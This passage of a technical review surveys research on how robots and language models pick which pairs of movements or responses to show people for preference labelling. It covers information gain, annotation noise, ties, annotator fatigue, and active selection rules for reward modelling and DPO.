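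The same calculation works for the plates. Suppose the owner's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their favourite speed. Asking the owner to compare speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 then gives the robot about 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2 and 8 gives it about 0.76 bits, over 100 times as much, even though the robot is equally unsure of the answer to both questions. Most owners would find the second question easy, although an owner whose favourite speed is exactly 5 would find both impossible.

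An easy question still provides almost no information if the robot can already predict the answer. A good question has an answer that is clear to the person but that the robot can't predict.

Information gain also stops favouring wide gaps as the robot learns. Once the remaining hypotheses are close together, the gain is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, the Fisher information from the statistical theory, times the variance in the estimated quality gap. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a question yields about 0.04 bits if the estimated gap is 0 and about 0.02 bits if it is 2. So near ties can be the better questions late in learning, if the options differ in features whose weights are still uncertain.

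### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches around an obstacle. For each task they created 100 simulated people with random weights and picked questions from 500,000 candidates. Information gain recovered the weights faster on every task and led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

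The simulated people followed the same choice rule that the software assumed, which is the best case for information gain. Information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, so much of its advantage over volume removal in ease of answering came from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

The study with real people had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule each came from. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

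| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain questions easier | yes (p < 0.005) | yes (p < 0.005) | yes (p < 0.005) |
| Fewer indistinguishable options | yes (p < 0.05) | yes (p < 0.005) | no significant difference reported |
| Learned behaviour preferred | yes (p < 0.05) | yes (p < 0.05) | not tested |

For the last measure, participants compared two movements, each optimised for the weights learned from one set of questions. Bıyık and colleagues left out the Fetch robot because computing its best movement would have taken too long.

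This is direct evidence that a rule that ignores the annotator's uncertainty can annoy people and make the robot learn less. The samples are small, though, and the study doesn't separate two possible reasons why the information-gain questions worked better. People may have made fewer mistakes on them, or the robot may have learned more from them because the movements differed more, even if people answered with the same care.

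It also provides little evidence about ties between very different options, such as a slow, careful movement and a fast, risky one, because volume removal often produced movements that people couldn't tell apart. To learn how well people answer such questions, a researcher would have to vary the quality gap and the feature differences separately.

Information gain also depends on a model of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues name this dependence as their main limitation. If the model overstates how consistent an owner is, it will underestimate their uncertainty, and the software will select questions whose options are too close in quality.

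### The 2020 follow-up

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same user study again, so it isn't a replication. It adds a first stage in which the person demonstrates the task before answering any questions. In simulations that used volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations worked worse than one on the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

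They also ran a separate study with 15 people on the physical Fetch robot. Participants trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 volume-removal questions. Participants thought the robot did the task better when trained with the questions, but they didn't rate the process as significantly easier (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the software to generate each question, and one had trouble working out what the questions were about.

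Easy questions may have a drawback of their own. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research by Habibian and colleagues, who found that questions chosen by information gain can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something when it has.

### When to stop asking

A robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and have the robot ask the question with the largest gain minus penalty. The robot stops when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question.

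They argue that this stopping rule is optimal because answers provide overlapping information. With a fixed list of questions, the robot learns at most as much from each answer as it would have if it had asked that question first. So if no single question is worth asking now, no fixed list is either. But the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, and an answer that teaches it little can make the next question much more useful. The rule is therefore a sensible guide, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot stops at the best time. In 2019 they also claimed that choosing the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. The 2020 paper no longer makes that claim, because the claim requires a mathematical property that information gain lacks when questions depend on earlier answers.

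The simulations used a cost that was lower when one feature differed much more than the others, on the assumption that people find such questions easier to interpret. This resembles the overlap that made answers more consistent in the Dutch health survey. The stopping rule ended the questions close to the best point on all four tasks, but the cost had been tuned on simulated people so that questions would end once learning levelled off. The theory doesn't determine how many seconds of someone's time a bit of information is worth, so a real designer has to decide.

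### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Robots that learn whole behaviours, such as walking, need hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and researchers usually test them with simulated teachers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made those teachers less perfect. One followed the Bradley-Terry model, one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, one gave more weight to the end of a clip, and one rated close pairs as equal.

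One study compared several ways of choosing pairs on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. One rule picked pairs on which three reward models' predictions differed most, and another picked pairs for which a single model's prediction was closest to 50/50. Both beat random selection, but rules that picked pairs to cover as many different movements as possible did not. When the teacher could answer "equal", the two uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules and still produced the best walking.

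Two differences could explain why this seems to contradict the robot-arm study, where choosing the pair closest to 50/50 also amounted to volume removal. Lee and colleagues chose from a random batch of pairs drawn from the robot's own attempts, so the software couldn't construct identical movements. Their reward model also learned from "equal" answers, so a tie still provided information.

Near ties may also be riskier with people than with these simulated teachers. The mistaken teacher was as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one, and none of the teachers got tired. Wrong answers from that teacher and from the one that followed the Bradley-Terry model hurt learning overall. B-Pref therefore shows that uncertain pairs can be useful when ties are labelled as ties and answering takes no effort, at least on this one task.

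### How different two movements have to be

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two options can be before real people can no longer choose between them. Five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot, then judged which of two other robots walked more like it in body height and tilt. Each person answered the same 105 questions, which varied in how much better one robot matched the reference than the other, and could reply "can't decide".

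On the closest pairs, people couldn't decide about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on those pairs. If they had been forced to answer and had guessed whenever they were undecided, they would have been right about 62% of the time (80% of the 40% they could judge, plus half of the rest), so close pairs are noisy but still informative. Some of the answers counted as wrong may not have been mistakes, since people could decide for themselves whether height or tilt mattered more.

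Everyone could always choose when the two robots' distances from the reference differed by more than 0.4 on the study's scale. That is a large difference. For example, one robot might match the reference while the other stands 16 centimetres too low and tilts by over 3 degrees.

Kadokawa and colleagues then used these results to build a simulated annotator that did not judge any pair below a chosen threshold. Their method, DAPPER, trains a new walking controller from scratch after each round of questions and rewards it for being easy to tell apart from earlier ones. The standard method keeps adjusting a single controller, so its movements tend to look alike. With the threshold at 0.4, DAPPER learned the target posture within 2,000 questions, but the standard method did not. At higher thresholds, the annotator could judge too few pairs, and DAPPER eventually failed too.

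DAPPER also won when the annotator could judge every pair, so its advantage must have come partly from the greater variety of movements. Favouring easy pairs too strongly slowed learning, because the software kept choosing the same few controllers. In the best setting, by the published formula, predicted ease changed the odds of picking an earlier controller by no more than 0.1%. Almost all of the benefit must therefore have come from training distinct controllers rather than from selecting easy pairs among existing ones.

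DAPPER and B-Pref reach different conclusions partly because they handle a simulated annotator's undecided answers differently. DAPPER discarded undecided pairs when training the reward model, so a near tie used up a question and gave the model no information about the reward. B-Pref would have used the same pair to train the model to rate the two movements about equally.

DAPPER also helped when an AI model replaced the human annotators, so boredom isn't the only reason close pairs can produce bad labels. GPT-5 judged frames from the videos, and a statistical test marked pairs without a clear difference as undecided. DAPPER reduced the share of undecided pairs from 47% with the standard method to 24%, and raised the share of correct labels among the remaining pairs from 62% to 85%.

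### Making a question easier without making it less informative

Designers can also build pairs around the robot's competing hypotheses about what a person wants. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) represents these hypotheses as sets of weights. It samples several sets that differ as much as possible, computes the best movement for each, and has people compare the most informative pair. For example, if a delivery robot's owner might care mostly about speed or might want to avoid grass, the robot shows the best route for each. The software can also change the imagined surroundings, such as by turning grass into gravel, until the two routes differ. In the user study, participants reported less mental effort than with earlier methods, and the software learned the reward more accurately.

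Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also try to direct the person's attention. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife may avoid the stove but forget to keep the blade away from other people. Their software detects which features the demonstrations neglected, asks about those, and tells the person to focus on them. In simulations with few questions, starting from this diagnosis improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the diagnosis and telling people what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other.

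The explanations reduce the number of features that people have to weigh, as overlap does in a survey, but leave the movements as different as before. People have to follow the instruction for this to work, because the software treats their answers as if they had ignored every other feature. If someone told to focus on the knife's distance from people rejects a movement because it passes too close to the stove, the software will attribute the choice to the wrong feature.

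### Answering time

A question that teaches twice as much but takes three times as long to answer teaches less per minute. Robot researchers have started to measure answering time, but they rarely isolate how it changes when the two options are close. In the DAPPER study, people took about 7 seconds per answer. Kadokawa and colleagues included this in the total training time, where ten answers took 70 seconds and training a controller took 12 to 13 minutes, so saving a few seconds per answer would barely shorten the total. Answering took longer than training only when they cut the standard method's training to a thirtieth of its usual length.

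Other tasks take longer. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot, and they spent an average of 27 seconds on each question, compared with 9 seconds trying out a movement that interested them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, includes a method in which people compare every pair of settings, for a total of 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, which left an average of less than 12 seconds per comparison for anyone trying to finish.

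*Beyond Labels* (2026) comes closest to testing whether harder questions take longer, although it used sets of words rather than robots. The researchers expected their information-gain rule to start with easy questions and move on to borderline cases, so they compared response times for the first five questions with those around questions 200 and 1,000. After adjusting for the number of words in each question, they found no measurable difference between the stages (p = 0.90). But the stage is only a rough proxy for difficulty, and people may have become faster with practice, which could hide any extra time the harder questions took.

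## Annotation records: how reliable labels are on close response pairs

Chatbot developers mostly have records of thousands of response pairs, with the label each annotator gave and sometimes how strong the preference was, while robot researchers can build two movements with a known difference and test whether people notice it. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts less reliable labels on close pairs, so these records are evidence against pairing responses of nearly equal quality only if they show more error than the model predicts, or annotator fatigue.

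Extra error is hard to distinguish from expected error, even when one person answers the same question twice. If they pick A with probability $p$ each time, they contradict themselves with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is twice $p(1-p)$, the factor that makes near ties informative in the statistical theory. Frequent contradictions on close pairs could therefore be expected error alone or include extra error, and researchers need an independent measure of the quality gap to tell which.

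### Agreement and rated strength

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a repeat test. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Implied chance of choosing the better response |
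|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% |

The last column applies the formula above, assuming that all pairs in a row have the same gap. This gives a gap of about 0.9 for slight preferences and 1.7 for strong ones. The true figures are probably a little higher, since a second answer of "about the same" counted as failing to repeat the choice. The rows differ by 15 points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unstable and built their reward model on only the 291 "much better" pairs. By the statistical theory, that may have been a mistake, because $p(1-p)$ is about 0.21 for the slight preferences and 0.13 for the strong ones.

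Agreement appears far higher in much larger datasets, but their developers filter out disagreement before release. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting three to five votes per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The developers kept the three votes that agreed best and deleted the pair if those three were still more than 2 points apart. When Khorasani and colleagues tested hidden votes from HelpSteer3, these matched the others 96% of the time for slight preferences and 100% of the time for stronger ones. The filter guarantees the 100% figure, because when two votes average 2 or more in favour of one response, any vote for the other response is at least 3 points away from one of them, and the pair would have been deleted.

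The 96% is also inflated, because a unanimous pair contributes three hidden votes to the test while a pair that splits two to one contributes only one. It is still well above chance, but it is a poor guide to how reliable a new label would be.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) reported annotator agreement before and after similar filtering of an earlier dataset. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the raw votes and 0.84 after they removed outlying votes and the most disputed pairs. It rose to 0.88 when they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average vote rounded to zero. They had therefore removed many of the closest pairs before anyone trained on the data.

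When two responses had the same helpfulness score out of five, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. They favoured the second response in 56% of slight preferences but only 52% of stronger ones. If better models had written more of the second responses, the imbalance should have been at least as large among the stronger preferences. A small bias towards whichever response annotators read last would fit these figures better, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

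Meta was already using ratings of preference strength to train Llama 2 in 2023, but "slightly better" does not correspond to a fixed gap in quality. In HelpSteer3, ratings cluster around "better" for general, science and coding prompts, and around a tie for prompts in languages other than English. A different company supplied the annotators for each group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies train annotators to hedge to different degrees, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

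Other ways to measure the quality gap give mixed results. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used an AI judge's earlier comparisons to estimate the gap between two arguments, and people agreed with one another more when the gap was wide. But in *VideoJudge* (2025), two annotators agreed on 94.8% of 250 pairs of answers about videos, although the ratings in each pair were only one point apart. A model had written those answers to match particular ratings, so a one-point difference may have been easy to see.

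None of these researchers randomly assigned pairs to be close or far apart. Close pairs might more often be poems and clear pairs more often arithmetic, and differences in taste in poetry could then explain the lower agreement. The strength ratings also come from the annotators themselves, so someone who is barely paying attention may answer "slightly better" and choose differently next time, whatever the responses are like. A proper test would take a good answer, randomly insert either one small error or several serious ones, and ask the same people to compare the altered version with the original twice.

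### What the noise estimates count

Some researchers estimate the share of labels in a dataset that are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published the following estimates:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
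| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that compares labels with a classifier's predictions, without anyone rereading the responses. It trains the classifier on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. It then flags a sample if the classifier gives a different label at least the average probability it gives that label on samples that carry it.

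The classifier's task on HH-RLHF seems to have been unfair. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that the dataset has about 161,000 training pairs, and the noise estimate covers 321,600 samples, almost exactly twice as many. So Pan and colleagues probably counted each response separately, as "chosen" or "rejected", and the classifier had to guess the label without seeing the other response.

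That produces apparent errors even when annotators make none. Suppose the two responses in each pair vary in quality independently, the annotator always picks the better one, and the classifier can see a response's exact quality. In half of all pairs, both responses are above average or both are below. If both are above, the rejected response looks mislabeled, and if both are below, the chosen one does. So one of the two labels in each of these pairs appears wrong, or 25% of all labels. Cleanlab's threshold would prevent some of these labels from being flagged, but not all.

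The three datasets with low estimates avoid this difficulty because Pan and colleagues used the datasets' ratings of single responses. The estimate for SHP, which draws on online forums, is close to 50%. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict that share of the labels if the two labels were equally common, so the estimate may reflect the classifier's performance more than the reliability of people's labels.

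*RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of labels in HH-RLHF that disagreed with a reward model. A chatbot trained with DPO on the revised dataset improved more than one trained on the original. The flips probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. But a model's labels also follow a more regular pattern than people's do, so the chatbot may have improved more simply because the revised labels were easier to learn from.

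Even a perfect reward model would disagree with many labels that annotators gave honestly, including 45 in 100 when the gap between the two responses is 0.2. A weak model disagrees with more, as Oprea and Bâra found on HH-RLHF.

In the memory study, such an estimate would be much too high. An AI judge that could see the users' memories predicted 59.6% of their strong preferences, so treating the judge as correct would imply that about 40% of those labels were errors. But the users were judging answers to their own questions, and their repeat judgments imply an error rate closer to 15%.

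Agreement between several AI judges wouldn't show that the labels are reliable, because models can share a bias. In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with one another over 90% of the time, well above the agreement among three PhD students. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests checking more directly by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. Experts should catch factual mistakes, but this check would still count some differences in taste as errors.

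### Carelessness, equal responses and different values

If each annotator judges a pair only once and anonymously, the records can't show why annotators disagree about it. Asking the same annotators again and including some pairs with an obvious winner can distinguish the main causes.

| Cause | The same person, asked again | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Changes their answer even on obvious pairs | Better checks on annotators, or more labels |
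| Nearly equal responses | Changes their answer on this pair but not on obvious ones | Accepting a tie, or moving on to another pair |
| Different values | Gives the same answer, and others keep giving the opposite one | A clearer request, or a model that represents both groups |

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect carelessness among ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses and click on the one they prefer. If careful users choose a stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

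$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12)$$

Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. They could be fully attentive if careful users also pick it 60% of the time. If careful users always picked it, the same record would mean an attentiveness of only 0.2. The developer therefore has to know $\mu$, the rate at which careful users pick the stronger model, which Cai and Li would estimate from a few dozen expert labels.

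When both responses come from the same model, $\mu$ is one half and the formula gives 50% for everybody, so careless and careful users have the same expected record. Pairs of nearly equal quality are a weak check on annotators for the same reason, and a queue of only near ties would make careless people hard to find.

When responses are close in quality, much of the disagreement can be about whether a difference is worth mentioning. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs when a tie counted as a separate verdict, and on 82.9% under a rule that was more lenient when one expert called a tie and the other named a winner. So most disagreements were probably between a tie and a winner, rather than between opposite winners. Collecting more labels would eventually identify a winner, but the difference might hardly matter.

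Values are a different problem because a larger sample only measures the split more precisely. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and recorded every cause they could see, so the percentages overlap:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

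Even the last row includes some disagreements that don't come from carelessness, since two readers can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. But Zhang and colleagues had first removed pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference, so their finding that taste causes more disagreement than mistakes do applies to pairs on which at least one person had more than a slight preference. The proportions could be quite different among near ties.

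They also found that ordinary reward models predicted about as decisive a winner when annotators disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. Their alternative model predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number, which made it noticeably better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

Mistaking one cause of inconsistent labels for another can lead to the wrong remedy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which someone gave the same chatbot response very different scores on different occasions. One person scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion, and would exclude or downweight such answers. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot, for which they recommend better questions. The cases involve scores rather than comparisons, and the proportions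 are rough because the researchers sorted the cases partly by topic.

In a second dataset, removing the annotators whose harm ratings were least consistent raised the average rating by about 13 points out of 100 and changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators had been more permissive, so a filter meant to remove noise also changed whose standards the data represented.

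### Time, drift and tiredness

There is very little published evidence on whether close response pairs take longer to judge or tire annotators, although much of the case against using such pairs depends on these claims.

The available timings mostly reflect reading time. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* needed 45–50 minutes to read and rank three long reports. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers plotted each person's times to look for fatigue, and an unusually fast reader kept a steady pace throughout. Neither set of timings separates close pairs from clear ones. If reading takes up most of the time, a little extra thought about a near tie may not add much to the total.

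*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotators making plain two-way choices took 45.2 seconds per example and their quality score fell by 0.08 an hour. The score fell more slowly for annotators who used a different answer format. But each format had only five annotators, so individual differences could explain the slower decline.

Studies of other labelling tasks have found mixed results. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled seven batches of text. By the last two batches, their average run of identical labels had grown from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and two of the three produced more runs of five or longer. Agreement also fell most steeply in those batches, which suggests that they were paying less attention to each text.

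*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, found less sign of tiredness. Its two annotators gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. One of them called passages "annoying" more often in the second batch, labelled on a different day, but the rate was steady within each batch. That annotator's standard seems to have shifted between sessions, so a developer who saved the close pairs for a later day could mistake such a shift for an effect of the responses being close in quality.

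These studies make it plausible that any long labelling job causes fatigue, but they don't show that near ties cause more of it. For chatbot responses, that claim is still based mainly on analogy with surveys.

### Near ties that nobody chose

Developers often draw both responses from the model they are training. As Cai and Li point out, each then wins half the time on average. The responses in a given pair can still differ widely in quality, since one may be right and the other wrong. But as a model improves, its bad answers become rarer and its samples may become more alike in quality.

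For example, suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 11% of random pairs differ in quality by less than 0.2. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, that share rises to 43%, even though nobody selected for near ties.

Recent studies find many ties. In the memory study, which used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, people called 148 of 821 pairs (18%) about the same, even though the researchers had picked the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences from each person's 100. Annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) marked 39 of 96 comparisons (41%) as equally good. Neither study ran the same test on older models, so it is reasonable to expect that ties are becoming more common with newer models, but nobody has yet measured this.

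A developer who wants wider quality gaps can pair responses from different models or use harder prompts. HelpSteer3 used 17 models, with a different one for each response in a pair, and most preferences in its general, science and coding data were clear. But a much weaker model may lose because of mistakes that the model in training no longer makes. The labels on those pairs would be reliable, but the model in training would learn little from them about choosing among its own answers.

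## Training experiments: choosing which response pairs to label

Annotation records can show how reliable the labels on close pairs are, but not whether those labels produce a better chatbot. To test that, researchers train a model several times with the same prompts and number of labels, changing only the rule that selects the pairs.

A selection rule never sees the true quality gap. It relies on the estimates of the model trained so far, so a pair that it treats as a near tie may have an obvious winner. Suppose a model has estimated the rewards of four answers to one prompt:

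| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.9 to −1.1 |

The common rules would choose quite different pairs:

| Rule | What it looks for | Pair | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A predicted probability near 50% | A and B | 0.1 |
| Maximum difference | The largest estimated gap | A and D | 3.5 |
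| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | Usually A and B | 0.1 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest answer and its most dangerous rival | A and B | 0.1 |
| InfoMax | The least certain prediction | B and C | 1.4 |
| Random | Nothing | Any of the six | 0.1 to 3.5 |

Double Thompson sampling, MaxMinLCB and InfoMax come from research on "dueling bandits", where a learner tries to find the best of several options by comparing two at a time. Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each answer from its plausible range, picks the answer with the highest draw, and then draws again to pick an opponent. MaxMinLCB picks the answer whose worst plausible result against any rival is best, and pairs it with the rival most likely to beat it. Both rules therefore tend to pair two strong answers.

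InfoMax ignores strength and ranks pairs by how far the predicted probability could move within the plausible range. If the estimated gap could be off by 1 in either direction, the probability could range from 27% to 73% for an estimated gap of 0, but only from 88% to 98% for an estimated gap of 3. So when all the estimates are equally uncertain, InfoMax also favours near ties.

D-optimal selection is not in the table because it requires the answers' features as well as their rewards. It would skip A and B if they were near-copies, but it might choose them if one was more accurate and the other briefer.

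### From disagreement to large gaps

An influential early experiment used simulated robots and video games instead of text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and trained several reward models on their answers. The software then sampled many new pairs and sent the contractors the ones on which the reward models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to choosing the most valuable question, and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting pairs by disagreement between reward models helped on some simulated robot tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

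A common way of measuring disagreement between models can confuse it with a near tie. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) scores each pair as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that rate clip A higher. Suppose four models put A's chance of winning at 95%, 95%, 5% and 5%. Half of them rate A higher, so the pair gets the highest possible score, 0.25. Predictions of 51%, 51%, 49% and 49% would get the same score, although all four models rate the clips as about equally good. The variance of the predicted probabilities would separate the two cases, at about 0.2 for the disagreement and 0.0001 for the likely tie.

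*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats disagreement among judges as distinct from near-equal quality. It selects prompts on which AI judges disagree about the responses, then removes ties and near ties before training with DPO. It also warns that prompts with high disagreement may simply have longer responses.

Success also depends on how a model's uncertainty is estimated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection under several methods of estimating uncertainty. Active selection clearly beat random selection when the estimates came from an ensemble of networks, but not when they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. It also did not beat random selection with the paper's new method. Researchers are still developing disagreement-based rules. For example, *AERO*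 (2026) uses an ensemble's disagreement to direct requests for feedback.

An early proposal for language models, *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), favored large gaps in predicted reward over near ties when selecting pairs for DPO. It first kept the prompts for which the chatbot's responses were most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its output, and then chose the pairs from those prompts with the largest predicted gaps.

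Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find pairs that the model ranked confidently and wrongly, because DPO changes the model most on such pairs. Each labelled pair changes the model in proportion to a weight, $\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{preferred}})$, where $r$ is the model's predicted reward for a response. If the two rewards differ by 4, the weight is 0.98 when the label contradicts the prediction and 0.02 when it agrees. If the rewards are equal, the weight is 0.5 whichever response the labeller prefers.

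That works only if the model is wrong often enough. If 10% of its confident predictions are wrong, the average weight at a gap of 4 is about 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a predicted tie. The average exceeds 0.5 only if more than half of those predictions are wrong. Averaging the squared weights, as Fisher information does, lowers this threshold to about a quarter. Responses with a large predicted gap probably also differ more in content, which makes each update larger and would lower the threshold further. But large predicted gaps should become less useful as the model improves.

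The rule also can't distinguish between pairs before training begins. The chatbot is still identical to DPO's frozen starting model, so every predicted gap is zero.

Muldrew and colleagues tested models of about 1 billion parameters on tasks that included summarisation, and improved the models' win rate by an average of 1–6% over random selection. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results.

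Later researchers have described this method in conflicting ways. *CoAct* (2026) includes a version that reverses the original rule by selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, which are near ties. Others have treated the method's entropy step as a search for predicted ties, although Muldrew and colleagues measured uncertainty about what the chatbot would write, not about which response would win. A result for "Muldrew's method" can therefore be evidence about near ties in one paper and about large gaps in another.

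### Eight rules for training a reward model

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) made a more direct comparison, testing eight selection rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The reward model was a small neural network that took as input a numerical summary, or embedding, of each prompt and response.

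In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts with ten responses each. Every rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates, and then they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. Existing reward models, which they call "golden", labelled the pairs instead of human annotators. Golden models were also the standard for testing how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

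D-optimal selection did best across the datasets and language models, and its results varied least between runs. It also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. A version that accounted for earlier labels did similarly well. The other rules, including entropy and maximum difference, were less accurate and less stable.

Comparing D-optimal selection with two of its competitors helps to explain its success. Each competitor uses only one of the two factors in Fisher information:

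| Rule | Uses $p(1-p)$ | Uses feature differences |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Yes | No |
| Design matrix | No | Yes |
| D-optimal | Yes | Yes |

The design-matrix rule selects pairs for varied feature differences, without using the predicted winner, which would be the right approach for metric questions. D-optimal selection beat both other methods, so an uncertain outcome seems useful, but only in combination with varied feature differences. This is good evidence for a moderate version of the case for near ties, and against choosing pairs only because the prediction is close to 50%.

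Shen and colleagues also plotted the pairs that each rule chose in a simple example with two features. Entropy selected points with similar rewards and behaved much like random selection. Maximum difference repeatedly paired extreme points with many others, which covered a wide range of rewards but could produce comparisons with predictable answers. They liken such comparisons to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

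The entropy rule improved most when it could pair answers to different prompts, such as an answer about tax with an answer about cooking. This is probably because two answers to the same prompt often share most of their features, so those predicted to tie may be near-copies. A predicted tie between answers to different prompts is more likely to involve large differences that cancel out. A reward model can easily compare such answers because it scores each one separately, but people might find it strange to judge whether a cooking answer is better as a cooking answer than a tax answer is as a tax answer.

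In Zhao and Jun's experiment, by contrast, D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. They kept the features fixed, whereas Shen and colleagues retrained the whole reward network after each round, which changed the features D-optimal selection used. Retraining may have prevented it from settling on directions it had already measured well, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

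### Thirty models and one judge

Developers want more than a reward model that ranks responses well. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used the pairs chosen by each rule to train both a reward model and, with DPO, a chatbot. The two tests sometimes gave opposite results.

For each prompt, 30 language models of widely varying ability wrote responses, and each selection rule chose two of them. An AI judge scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average became the preferred response. Both kinds of training started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

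Besides the rules already described, Melikidze and colleagues tested two new ones that favor pairs with large gaps. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws random rewards from the plausible ranges and pairs the response with the highest reward in one draw with the response with the lowest in another. DeltaUCB chooses the pair whose gap could plausibly be largest. In the example with four answers, both would usually pair a strong answer with D. They also tested MaxMin, which has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. Finally, they tested DeltaQwen, which pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and always labels the larger model's response as preferred, so it needs no judge.

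The table shows how much each rule improved on the starting model. The chatbot score averages four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The reward-model score comes from RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models identify better responses.

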